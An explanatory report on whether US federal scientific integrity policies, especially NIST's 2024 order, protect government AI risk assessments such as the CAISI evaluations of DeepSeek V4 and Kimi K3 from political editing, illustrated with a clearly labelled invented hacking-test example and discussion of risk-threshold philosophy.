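# Federal Scientific Integrity Policies and the Protection of Government AI Risk Assessments

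## How a federal AI risk assessment is made and where it can be changed

Scientific integrity policies are US government agencies' internal rules on the honest conduct, use and communication of science. Some versions also forbid political interference, in which officials shape or suppress scientific work for political reasons and without a scientific justification. The earliest of these policies are more than a decade older than the government's testing of advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Whether these policies can protect the test results from political editing is an open question, and depends a good deal on who does the testing and how a result becomes a published finding.

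### The testing center and the officials above it

The main federal office for assessing AI risks is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It got its present name after President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Department of Commerce's web page *Super Intelligence*. The center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and runs unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also evaluates foreign models.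 Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Neither the government nor AI companies are legally required to heed its findings, a weakness that is central to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Commerce Department. NIST works on measurement, publishes guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards, but it does not regulate AI companies. Its place in the department is set by a standing Commerce Department order, *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2016), under which the President appoints the NIST director with the Senate's consent and the director reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The Deputy Secretary is the Secretary's principal deputy in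 all department matters and takes on any duties the Secretary assigns. The White House is above them both.

On paper, this chain leaves the lower levels very little authority of their own. In the order on its overall structure, the Department of Commerce (2012) noted that the law places nearly all of the department's functions in the Secretary personally. When the Secretary delegates a power, the Secretary keeps "coequal authority" over it unless an order expressly provides otherwise. The NIST director's powers are also subject to the Secretary's policies and directives. As far as these two orders go, then, the Secretary could personally decide whether a test report goes out without first taking any power back from NIST.

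Fewer officials now also stand between the testers and the political level. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became its acting head. NIST (2026) had announced Raman's confirmation only on July 6. In early November the center still had no permanent director, so one presidential appointee fills two positions in the chain of command. There may also be a second chain of command. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's officials would answer to the national cyber director and the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which writes government-wide guidance on scientific integrity.

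The Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and Raman are political appointees, chosen by the President or the President's team. Most of NIST's scientists are career employees, who are hired on merit and stay when administrations change. Appointees' job is to carry out the President's policy, which includes having views on what the government should do about a dangerous model. This doesn't make them less honest than career employees, but it becomes a problem when those views influence the assessment of how dangerous the model is.

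### What integrity policies are for

*Federal Scientific Integrity Policies* (Gallo, 2022), a primer for Congress, found no uniform definition of scientific integrity across the government, though agencies' policies generally cover honest research, open communication and the proper use of science in decisions.

Federal scientific integrity policies go back to a memorandum of March 9, 2009, in which President Obama told OSTP's director, John Holdren, to draft guidance and said every agency should have procedures for cases where someone may have compromised scientific information. Holdren issued the guidance on December 17, 2010. It covered the foundations of scientific integrity, public communication, advisory committees and the professional development of government scientists, and it let agencies devise their own mechanisms. More than twenty departments and agencies then wrote policies,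 including NIST in 2011, and another presidential memorandum in 2021 led to stricter rules.

Gallo quotes the Department of Agriculture's definition at length as a typical agency definition. It lists ways to compromise scientific integrity, including misrepresenting the uncertainties in a scientific product, interfering politically with the work or its release, censoring findings, and altering them in public communications. She also quotes the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which holds that people don't breach scientific integrity by accepting a finding but disagreeing about what to do, or by having differing informed opinions on the science.

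### From a test to a finding

A risk assessment is a technical estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be, along with how certain that estimate is. For AI models, the assessment is usually based on a test of what the model can do. The center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, is a good example of such a test.

The center, then called CAISI, tested the model in April and published the results on May 1 (CAISI, 2026). Its staff used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five fields that ranged from mathematics to hacking, and they committed to that set rather than picking benchmarks by their results. The hacking benchmark drew on 285 difficult puzzles. The staff ran the model with the settings its developer recommended, and reproduced one of the developer's published scores to check that they had set it up properly. They also limited how much text the model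 could process, because a model that can process more text tends to solve more tasks.

Then came the adding up. The staff borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. With equal weight for each of the five fields, the fit put DeepSeek V4 at 800 points, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the gap is large. The headline finding turned the gap into time: DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier.

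The evaluators made choices at every stage, and a competent evaluator might have made some of them differently. In July, the center and its British counterpart tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) disclosed that they switched off the safeguards of the American models used for comparison, in order to measure the most those models could do. With the safeguards on, the tests would have measured the products customers get, and the American models could well have scored lower.

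Both evaluations compared models with one another but did not set a risk threshold, the level of measured capability or estimated risk at which some action or warning should follow. A threshold makes every earlier choice in the assessment matter more, because a difference of one or two points can then determine whether anyone is warned.

### An invented example

The following example is invented. No agency has run this test, and the figures describe no real model. (DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 each scored 32% on a real hacking benchmark, which is a coincidence.)

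Suppose CAISI gives a new model 200 hacking tasks. The center's staff have written down beforehand that if the model solves at least 30%, the center will warn other agencies that the model could give real help to an attacker. The model solves 64, or 32%, so the warning is due.

The 32% score is uncertain because the 200 tasks are a sample of those the staff could have set, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different score. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives √(0.32 × 0.68 / 200), or about 3.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 25.5% to 38.5%, and so includes the 30% threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 30% would, by luck alone, solve 64 or more of the tasks nearly three times in ten.

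The warning follows from the rule, but only narrowly, and an official who opposes issuing it has at least seven ways to stop it.

| Change | In the invented example | What it touches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alter the count | Five solved tasks go down as failures; 59 of 200 is 29.5% | Data |
| Drop tasks | Twenty tasks leave the test, 14 of them solved; 50 of 180 is 27.8% | Data |
| Move the threshold | The line goes from 30% to 40%; the score stays at 32% | Judgment |
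| Misstate the uncertainty | The report calls the result too uncertain to mean anything | Judgment |
| Rewrite the summary | The tables keep 64 of 200; the first page speaks of "limited" ability | Judgment and publication |
| Withhold or delay the report | The finished report waits four months for approval | Publication |
| Stop the test | Nobody runs the 200 tasks | Data, before any exist |

Altering the count is the crudest of these and the easiest to prove, because the computer logs of the test still hold the true results. Changing the count by only five tasks out of 200 is enough to change the assessment.

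Dropping tasks is harder to judge, because honest evaluators also do it when tasks turn out to be broken or the software fails halfway. In the DeepSeek evaluation, the center left two benchmarks out of its cost comparison, one because the method could not handle its scoring and the other after technical trouble with a run, and it disclosed both reasons. The official in the example dropped tasks after the score came in and did not disclose it, which would suggest manipulation. The choice of tasks can matter a great deal even when every score is accurate. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as good as American models some two months old, compared with eight months in the center's evaluation.

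An official could remove the warning without falsifying any result by raising the threshold from 30% to 40%, which is above the top of the interval. The official could also keep the threshold at 30% but announce that the whole interval must now be above it. The lower end is 25.5%, so the report would again contain no warning. Either change can have a respectable reason, since false alarms do harm and 30% may have been a poor choice. But a reason given only after the score is known deserves more suspicion than one recorded before the test.

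A false statement about uncertainty can be very close to a true one. The interval does include 30%, and a careful report would mention that. But the test was still informative, because 32% is the best estimate and the interval firmly excludes both a harmless 10% and an alarming 60%. An official could instead print a false interval, which would falsify the data much as altering the count would. Smaller tests make it easier to dismiss a result this way. With 50 tasks instead of 200, the same 32% would have an interval twice as wide, from about 19% to 45%. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, had to give Kimi K3's overall hacking ability a wider interval than other models' because the estimate rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

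Rewriting the summary is effective because most readers read no further. Few people outside the field will remember 800 points, give or take 28, but "eight months behind" is easy to repeat. Some editing of summaries is ordinary and useful, and a word such as "limited" is hard to call false when the report gives no standard of comparison.

Delay can make a report less useful without changing a word of it. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before the developer planned to let anyone download it. Nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, so a warning that arrives four months later is mostly too late to act on. Yet approvals can also be slow for innocent reasons. *NIST Scientific Integrity Program* (Andrews and Zwolak, 2024) records that NIST's integrity officer received five concerns in the year to September 2024, two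 of which alleged that undue influence had delayed approvals. NIST concluded that undue influence had caused neither delay. That may well be right, but the annual report gives no details that would let an outsider judge.

Stopping the test leaves the least evidence, because there is no log, no draft and no scientist whose finding was changed. It also looks like routine management, since a center with $10 million a year must turn down most of the tests it might run. The center's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a test may also fail to happen because a company declined, and from outside that looks the same as a test that officials stopped.

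Officials could also use any of the seven to overstate a risk. For example, an official who wanted a warning about a foreign competitor's model that had scored 28% could drop the tasks it failed, lower the threshold to 25%, or leave out the interval and announce that the model had crossed the threshold.

Three of the seven look like clear breaches under the Agriculture Department's list: altering the count, misstating the uncertainty, and holding back the report for political reasons. Dropping tasks or softening the summary would be a breach only if somebody could show that the change was "inappropriate". The list has no separate entry for moving a threshold or for failing to commission a test.

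## Whether a risk threshold is a scientific finding or a policy choice

An integrity rule protects scientific work, so it can protect a threshold only to the extent that the threshold is scientific. In the invented hacking test, an official who moves the line from 30% to 40% has tampered with science if the line is a finding, but may just be doing the job if it is a policy choice. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about such thresholds since the 1950s, mostly for drugs, vaccines and toxic chemicals. Most of what they worked out also applies to AI, where the facts are less certain.

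### The arithmetic of a threshold

The simplest threshold comes from comparing two costs. Suppose a government can take a precaution at cost C, such as holding up a model's release, and the precaution would fully prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. If the government acts, it pays C for certain. If it doesn't act, it loses pL on average. Acting is the cheaper course when pL is greater than C, so the threshold probability is

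p* = C / L

If acting costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, the threshold p* is 1%. If someone values the same loss at $20 billion, p* is 5%. Suppose the government's scientists put the probability of the loss at 3%. The expected loss is $3 billion on the higher valuation and $600 million on the lower one, so the government should act in the first case but not in the second, even though the data and the probability estimate are the same in both.

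This applies what the philosopher Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion, the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected value, given how likely you think each outcome is and how much you care about it. Because p* depends only on the ratio of C to L, doubling both does not change it.

Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that a precaution prevents the entire loss. If it prevents only half, the probability needed to justify it doubles from 1% to 2%. The size of the loss, L, is partly a matter of fact and partly a value judgment. Economists can estimate what an attack on a hospital network would cost in repairs and lost business, but they can't discover how many dollars a death is worth. Two people who put L at $20 billion and $100 billion may disagree about the economic damage or about the value of a life.

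The 30% line is what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a capability threshold, which is a level of ability beyond which a system counts as too risky, rather than a probability of harm. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. They think risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advise companies to set a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. If the center followed that advice, its 30% would rest on a value judgment like p* and a factual belief about which test score corresponds to that much risk.

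### Assessment and management

The usual American way of separating the facts from the choices comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), commonly called the Red Book. Congress requested the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. The Red Book defined risk assessment as using the facts to describe the health effects of exposure to a hazard, and risk management as weighing policy alternatives and choosing one in light of social, economic and political concerns. Under these definitions, estimating the 3% is risk assessment, and deciding whether to act at 1% or 5% is risk management.

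However, the committee didn't think the division was clean. Assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions. The committee counted 25 points where this happens in deciding whether a chemical is a hazard, and 13 more in relating dose to harm. One of the 13 is how to extrapolate from the high doses given to laboratory animals to much lower ones. An earlier study had calculated the dose of a carcinogenic nitrosamine that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Using data from the same experiment, three models gave 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold range.

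The National Research Council called such choices "risk assessment policy" and described two ways the wish to regulate can influence them. An agency might lean the same way for every chemical, for example by always using the cautious model. Or it might use the cautious model for chemicals it wants to regulate and a less cautious one for those it doesn't. The agency can at least announce and defend a consistent preference, whereas someone who wanted to rig a result would choose the model case by case.

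The committee's recommendations were modest. It advised agencies to set uniform guidelines for these assumptions in advance, have independent scientists review major assessments, and explain in writing why they chose one assumption over another. It advised against moving assessment into a separate organization, since a move would produce no new knowledge and would make it harder for assessors and regulators to talk to each other.

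Testing AI models involves a gap much like the one between rats and people. A benchmark measures how well a model solves hacking puzzles, while the harm at issue is an attack on a real network with people defending it. In the invented example, suppose two evaluators see the same score of 32%. One assumes that skill at puzzles carries over fully and puts the chance of a major attack at 3%. The other assumes that defenders would stop nine in ten such attacks and puts it at 0.3%. With p* at 1%, the government acts on the first estimate but not on the second.

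A capability threshold spares staff from arguing about this each time they test a model, but it doesn't settle the argument. Whoever picked 30% had to guess how solving puzzles relates to carrying out attacks, and people who see only the threshold can't see that guess.

### Why accepting a finding can involve the costs of error

Some philosophers have gone further than the Red Book and argued that values belong inside scientific reasoning. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that because no evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We'd want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

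In the hacking test, for example, suppose the staff warn whenever a model solves at least 60 of the 200 tasks. By chance, they would fail to warn about a model with a true success rate of 35%, which warrants a warning, about 6% of the time. They would give a false alarm about a model with a true rate of 25% about as often. If they instead warn only when the whole 95% interval lies above 30%, which takes 74 solved tasks, they would almost never give a false alarm about the 25% model, but they would miss the 35% model about 70% of the time.

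Statistics can't determine which of these rules is better, because that depends on how much worse a missed warning is than a false one, and so again on C and L. Expanding the test to 800 tasks would bring both error rates well below 1% under the simple 30% rule, but it would require writing 600 more tasks.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, also arises long before anyone accepts a conclusion, in the choice of method and the reading of the data. Her main example was a 1978 study at Dow Chemical, in which toxicologists fed dioxin to rats for two years and looked for liver tumors. Pathologists reexamined the study's slides in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each reading gave different tumor counts. The seven pathologists in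 1990 couldn't agree, so they voted, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result of their reading.

Honest pathologists can understate the danger by calling every borderline growth harmless, or overstate it by calling them all cancer. Hiding the doses from them would normally help, but in this study the two higher doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them. With 50 rats at each dose, the study also couldn't have detected a 1% rise in cancer, so a dose that appeared harmless might not have been. Countries that assumed dioxin had a safe level allowed about 100 times as much of it as countries that didn't, such as the United States.

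Hacking puzzles tend to have definite answers, so they should produce fewer borderline cases than rat livers. Some will remain, because a model might reach the right answer by a route the task's author never intended, or fail only because the test software stopped it early. A strict grader and a lenient one could differ in good faith by five tasks out of 200, which was enough to lower the result in the example from 32% to 29.5%. Fraud could produce the same change, and a reviewer would need the logs and the grading rules to tell the two apart.

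Douglas argues that the consequences of error can affect how much evidence a scientist demands but are never evidence themselves, so her account doesn't entitle officials to edit findings as they like. An official might reasonably tell the center to warn on weaker evidence because a missed attack would be terrible, or to demand stronger evidence because false alarms are expensive. An official who wants 29.5% because a warning would embarrass a company has no such justification. But that official can also claim that false alarms are expensive, and anyone investigating a complaint would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

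### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is very probably free of live virus. A physician wants it for a child, and a veterinarian wants it for a pet monkey. The physician needs to be surer than the veterinarian, so they can both use a probability, but any single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" might be wrong for one of them.

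I take this to be the best reason for protecting an estimate even from an official who is entitled to set the threshold.

A power company, an intelligence agency and a foreign government each have their own cost of taking precautions (C) and their own loss if they take none and the harm occurs (L). Each can use an estimate of 3%, but "no warning" is useful only to those who share the center's view of these costs.

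Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists don't accept that kind of hypothesis either. He admitted that his position needed a satisfactory theory of probability, which he didn't have, and that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

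Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argued that scientists can avoid the problem by making weaker claims. If they can't justify a probability, they can give a range, show the results under several models, or say what follows from a certain assumption. They can keep weakening a claim until it is about as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. His example is the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations climate science body. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and suggests what kind of statement suits each one.

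Douglas had already objected, in a 2009 book that Betz quotes, that someone must still judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answered that this is a problem for ambitious claims but not for sufficiently modest ones. For the hacking test, a modest report might state that the model solved 64 of 200 tasks, that the chance of a major attack is about 3% if that skill carries over fully to defended networks and about 0.3% if only a tenth of it does, and that the staff can't tell which is closer. An official whose p* is 5% doesn't need to resolve that doubt, because both estimates are below 5%. If p* is 1%, it lies between the two estimates, and the official must make a policy decision about how to handle the doubt.

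Careful wording works well in the body of a report, but less well on its first page. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that even the climate panel must "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for science advisers, who for practical reasons can't avoid value judgments. A warning is an extreme case because the center must either issue it or not, however carefully it is worded.

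Hedging is also easy to abuse. An official who wanted to bury a result could insist, in the name of caution, on the sentence "The test cannot rule out that the model is harmless," which is true of many tests if "harmless" is vague enough.

### The science charade

If thresholds mix facts and values, agencies have a motive to present them as purely scientific. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) accused agencies of exaggerating the role of science in setting limits on toxic substances to avoid answering for the underlying policy choices. The typical law told an agency to prevent "unreasonable" risk. The agency turned that phrase into a number, such as harm to no more than one person in a million, which was openly a policy choice. It then had to find the concentration that matched the number, which science alone couldn't determine. Experiments can show how many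 nasal tumors large doses of formaldehyde cause in mice, but they can't establish what small doses do to people.

*The "Bad Science" Fiction* (2003) describes such decisions as a zigzag between science and policy, beginning with the question of how much risk to tolerate. From outside, all the steps can look equally technical. Wagner thought political, legal and bureaucratic pressures made it rational for agencies to leave that impression in place, but she thought the results were bad. By 1987, agencies had issued less than 15% of the standards they needed under science-based laws. She blamed part of the delay on the charade of presenting policy choices as science, because it kept experts debating incomplete science. Wagner (2013), in *Science in Regulation*, noted that critics had spent three decades faulting federal agencies for being unclear about the role of science in their decisions.

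An AI testing center could easily do the same. Suppose the staff pick a threshold of 30% because they are worried about hacking, then publish it as the point at which a model "becomes dangerous". An integrity rule that protected that number would be protecting the staff's policy preference from the people entitled to overrule it. An appointee who raises the threshold to 40% and calls it an improvement in methodology is also presenting a policy choice as science.

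Wagner proposed requiring agencies to separate the science from the policy and having courts check whether they had done so accurately. But she acknowledged that usually only experts can tell where the science ends and the policy begins. In AI testing, many of those experts work for the center or for the companies whose models it tests.

### Who should choose the number

There is a strong case for letting elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable. A threshold trades harm to some people against harm to others. Delaying a model hurts its developer and would-be customers, while an attack hurts hospital patients and others who had no say. Voters can remove a president who gets that balance wrong, but they can't remove a career scientist at NIST. Betz bases his defense of value-free science on this point, arguing that in a democracy public institutions, rather than a handful of experts,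 should set collective goals. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, also leaves such choices to society and suggests that advisers identify the values they rely on as separate premises. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds for AI. On their view, the Commerce Department's testing center would be an odd body to make the final choice, because it isn't a regulator.

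One objection to relying on neutral science for this kind of legitimacy is that parties with money and connections can nearly always find a credentialed expert to make a respectable technical case for the answer they want (*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, 2023). An official who dislikes the 3% could probably find someone to defend 0.3%. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a second opinion that arrives after the first proved inconvenient, but it doesn't show that scientists should set the threshold.

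The democratic argument supports letting officials set the threshold, but not letting them change the estimate. An official who thinks a 3% risk is too low to justify action can explain that the loss is valued at $20 billion, the precaution costs $1 billion, and the government will therefore act at 5%. Congress, the press and voters can then dispute the $20 billion. If the official has the 3% rewritten as 0.8% instead, the government still does nothing, but the decision looks like a measurement, so people outside government don't know there was a choice and can't hold the official to account for it.

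Openness also carries risks. A developer that knows the exact tasks and threshold might train a model to score just below it, and some details of a hacking or biology test could help an attacker. These are reasons to keep parts of the record from the public for a while, but not to go without a record or to keep it from congressional overseers with the right clearances.

### The parts a rule can protect

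The measurement is the easiest part to protect. It includes the list of tasks, the grading rules, the logs and the score of 64 out of 200. A rule can also cover the uncertainty, meaning the interval around the score and the range of harm estimates that different assumptions produce. It can cover the factual part of C and L as well. An official may decide how much a given amount of damage matters, but may not falsify an economist's estimate of it.

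Estimating harm from a score is harder to protect with a rule, because there may be no correct estimate. A rule can still require staff to write down their assumptions before they see the score, show what results the main alternative assumptions would give, and explain any later change. The same applies to deciding how much evidence a warning requires, such as 60 solved tasks or 74.

A rule can also require a record of who chose the threshold, when, and how they weighed the consequences. People who disagree on most other points in this debate nearly agree on this. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgments, the National Research Council wanted written reasons for choices among assumptions, and Betz points out that Douglas herself favors stating such values explicitly as conditions on a result.

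Scientific integrity rules do not cover the threshold itself, the value placed on the loss, the balance between false alarms and missed warnings, or the final decision to act. The 2025 order on Gold Standard Science expressly excludes the non-scientific aspects of decisions. An official could therefore raise the threshold to 40% the day after receiving the score, and give a reason, without breaking any rule about science.

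One such change to the threshold proves little, but records from a dozen tests could show whether it changed only for certain companies' models. That would be the case-by-case bias that the Red Book described in 1983.

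## The 2021 memorandum and the integrity rules written under it

In *Memorandum on Restoring Trust in Government Through Scientific Integrity and Evidence-Based Policymaking*, issued a week after he took office, President Biden (2021) told OSTP's director to make sure every agency banned "improper political interference" in research and data collection and prevented the suppression or distortion of results. The rules agencies wrote over the next four years provided much of the protection an AI risk assessment would need, though they worked better against some kinds of tampering than others.

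The memorandum required more of agencies than the 2010 guidance had. Each agency's policy now had to cover all employees, however they were appointed, which brought in political appointees. Every agency, even one that did no research, had to name a senior career employee as its integrity official. Agencies also had to publish procedures for reporting and investigating alleged violations and for appealing the findings, and to report the number of cases each year. OSTP's director would check the draft policies and tell agencies what to fix.

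Two provisos near the end of the memorandum limited its effect. It did not impair the legal authority of a department or its head, and it gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. The law places nearly all of the Commerce Department's functions in the Secretary personally, so the first proviso left the Secretary's power over NIST intact. Any president could also revoke the memorandum, and President Trump did so through Executive Order 14154, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*.

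### The task force and the problem of senior officials

Biden also ordered a review of the existing policies, which a task force of 57 people from 29 agencies carried out. One member, Anne Andrews, later revised NIST's own rules. The task force's report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Protecting the Integrity of Government Science* (2022), found few violations relative to the size of federal science, though staff probably underreported them. Agencies were generally equipped to deal with scientists who faked data, because research has long-standing norms and procedures for that.

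Violations by senior officials were much harder to deal with. Each agency enforces its own policy, and its leaders probably outrank the integrity official. Staff may be less willing to pursue a complaint against a leader, and have few meaningful penalties to impose. The task force suggested that an interagency body could help with cases that a single agency couldn't handle.

Two of its main examples came from the Commerce Department. In 2019, political officials had the department's weather and oceans agency, NOAA, issue a statement contradicting its own hurricane forecasters. Investigators found violations of NOAA's policy, but the department punished no one, because the officials who could have done so had ordered the statement.

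The other example, from the 2020 census, is closer to the argument over thresholds. The Census Bureau advised the Secretary of Commerce not to ask about citizenship, because the question would almost certainly lower the response rate and could seriously damage the quality of the count. He added the question anyway. A Secretary is entitled to reject advice, but he defended the decision as necessary for "complete and accurate data", which made it sound like a statistical judgment. The Supreme Court later called his reasoning "contrived", and the census went ahead without the question.

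The task force admitted that the line between proper intervention and interference is often unclear without deeper analysis. A supervisor might rewrite a report's conclusions because they found a flaw in the analysis or because they want a different policy, and the edits can look the same.

The report discussed artificial intelligence as a research tool that might introduce bias if its training data were unrepresentative or its workings opaque, but not as a hazard that government scientists would assess. The task force was also reviewing its members' own work to some extent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Things to Know About the Recent Scientific Integrity Report* (2022) noted that the members were officials responsible for carrying out integrity policies, and it called the agencies' self-reviews insufficient.

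### The framework of January 2023

In January 2023, OSTP turned the findings into a framework for agencies that combined requirements with recommendations, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity*. The framework also gave the government a common definition of scientific integrity, which Gallo had found missing two months earlier. The definition begins with "adherence to professional practices, ethical behavior, and the principles of honesty and objectivity", and it includes protection from inappropriate influence as a hallmark of integrity.

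The framework's effect is visible in two policies that followed it. The *Final Scientific Integrity Policy* (2024) of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has the same seven headings as NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) and many of the same sentences. The headings range from protecting scientific processes and the free flow of information to accountability and advisory committees. NIST's revision log shows that Andrews worked OSTP's comments into the draft in July 2023.

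Agencies still had some room to vary the wording, and small differences could matter. Under the HHS policy, an official can justify interfering with scientific work on scientific, legal or security grounds. NIST's definition allows only scientific grounds, although other parts of its order defer to privacy and classification rules. NOAA's *Scientific Integrity* (2022), which predates the framework, counts suppressing findings as interference unless an executive order, presidential memorandum or other legal authority explicitly requires it. A president could therefore order suppression at NOAA in writing without anyone breaking the policy.

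### What NIST's order prohibited

NIST issued the third version of its integrity directive, Order 5101.00, on March 12, 2024. It defines inappropriate influence as an attempt to shape or interfere in scientific work, or its communication or use, "against well-accepted scientific methods and theories without scientific justification". Because the definition covers attempts, a scientist who refuses an improper request can still report it.

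Political interference is inappropriate influence that comes from political officials, has a political motive, or seeks partisan, ideological or regional advantage. The order bans all inappropriate influence, so a complainant need not prove a political motive. This removes some of the difficulty of telling an official who sincerely worries about false alarms from one who wants to spare a company embarrassment. If either official has a score changed from 32% to 29.5%, the test is whether the change has a scientific justification.

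The same definition does not cover a political choice that is scientifically defensible. An appointee might insist that the assessment of a favored company's model assume defenders would stop nine in ten attacks, and could probably find a respectable argument for that assumption. Doing this for one company after another would be the case-by-case bias that the Red Book warned about, even though no single decision would have to violate accepted methods.

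The order explicitly covers political appointees, as well as all NIST staff, interns and advisory committee members. "Staff" includes associates who work at NIST but are not federal employees. The order applies to all of these people when they propose, conduct, review or communicate about science. It also applies to managers who supervise scientific work and use its results in decisions "at or for NIST".

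Several clauses deal with the stage between a finished test and a published report:

- Officials, including press officers, may neither ask nor direct scientists to alter the presentation of findings in a way that may compromise their objectivity or accuracy.
- Clearance procedures must forbid censorship, suppression and "unreasonable delay".
- If a document relies heavily on a scientist's research, the scientist must have the option of reviewing its scientific content.
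- Managers may not intimidate or coerce scientists into changing data, findings or professional opinions.

The ban on asking is particularly useful because a senior official rarely needs to give an order. A remark that the first page seems alarmist may be enough. The clause on delay is weaker because it sets no specific time limit.

The order also leaves NIST's appointees and other leaders considerable freedom. It recognizes their "legitimate obligations in setting research priorities", but adds that priorities should not be used to suppress findings that may affect corporate or other interests. It allows for contractual constraints, which might include a confidentiality term in an agreement with an AI developer.

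Scientists also may not make statements in official communications that readers could take as judgments or recommendations on government policy, unless they have approval under the Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008), a department-wide order. The result "64 of 200 tasks" is clearly scientific. But an official could treat a warning that other agencies should prepare for attacks as an unapproved policy recommendation and withhold it, while releasing every number behind it.

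### The path of a complaint

The 2024 order let staff complain to NIST's Scientific Integrity Officer about suspected violations they had not witnessed, as long as they complained in good faith. For example, someone at the testing center could report hearing that an official had the summary of the hacking report softened. The order also encouraged staff to ask the officer for advice before a violation occurred.

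The officer would first assess whether the complaint concerned scientific integrity. An allegation of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism would go through NIST's separate process for research misconduct, and the officer would report any possible crime to the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog. If an integrity complaint went to a full investigation, the "deciding official" would normally be NIST's Associate Director for Laboratory Programs. That director also served as NIST's chief scientist, appointed the integrity officer and was the officer's superior.

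That arrangement would be a poor way to judge a complaint about the NIST director, who is above everyone involved, though it might be good enough for one about a laboratory manager. The order therefore required that complaints about leaders in the director's office be referred to the Commerce Department's integrity officer or "an appropriate outside organization", but it didn't specify which. An outside organization would have been more independent of the Secretary than the department's own officer.

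The order also required the director to support the integrity officer's independence and barred leaders from editing the substance of the officer's annual report, which includes the number of investigations. If investigators upheld a complaint, NIST had to correct the scientific record and take administrative action.

But the order itself set no deadline for a decision, leaving the detailed steps to a separate procedure. It also had no provision for freezing a disputed edit or releasing a delayed report while a complaint was pending. A correction six months later would still be useful for much of NIST's work, but far less so for a model that was about to become available for download, as Kimi K3 was.

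### The two changes of January 2025

On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department adopted a department-wide integrity order, DAO 216-23. Its earlier policy was a 2011 memorandum, according to NOAA's *SIC Department of Commerce and Other Policies*, and the department's general counsel had updated the guidance in March 2012. The Department of Commerce's *Updates*, a log of changes to its directives, lists the January 2025 order as a revision, but the log, which goes back to 2022, has no earlier version. NIST's March 2024 order had listed the Commerce order's number as "TBD".

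The Department of Commerce's web page for DAO 216-23 now carries its replacement, *Scientific Integrity* (2026). The department's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025), which its new leaders sent to OSTP in August 2025, briefly describes the January 2025 order. According to the plan, the order required a scientific integrity officer in each bureau and included mandates on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in hiring scientists and generating data. By then, the department had paused the order and was drafting a new one.

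The plan's description of the order came from officials who were getting rid of it and had little reason to dwell on any protections against political interference. The omission matters because a department-wide order could have covered appointees on the Secretary's own staff, whom a NIST directive could not clearly reach. The description leaves unclear whether this order covered them.

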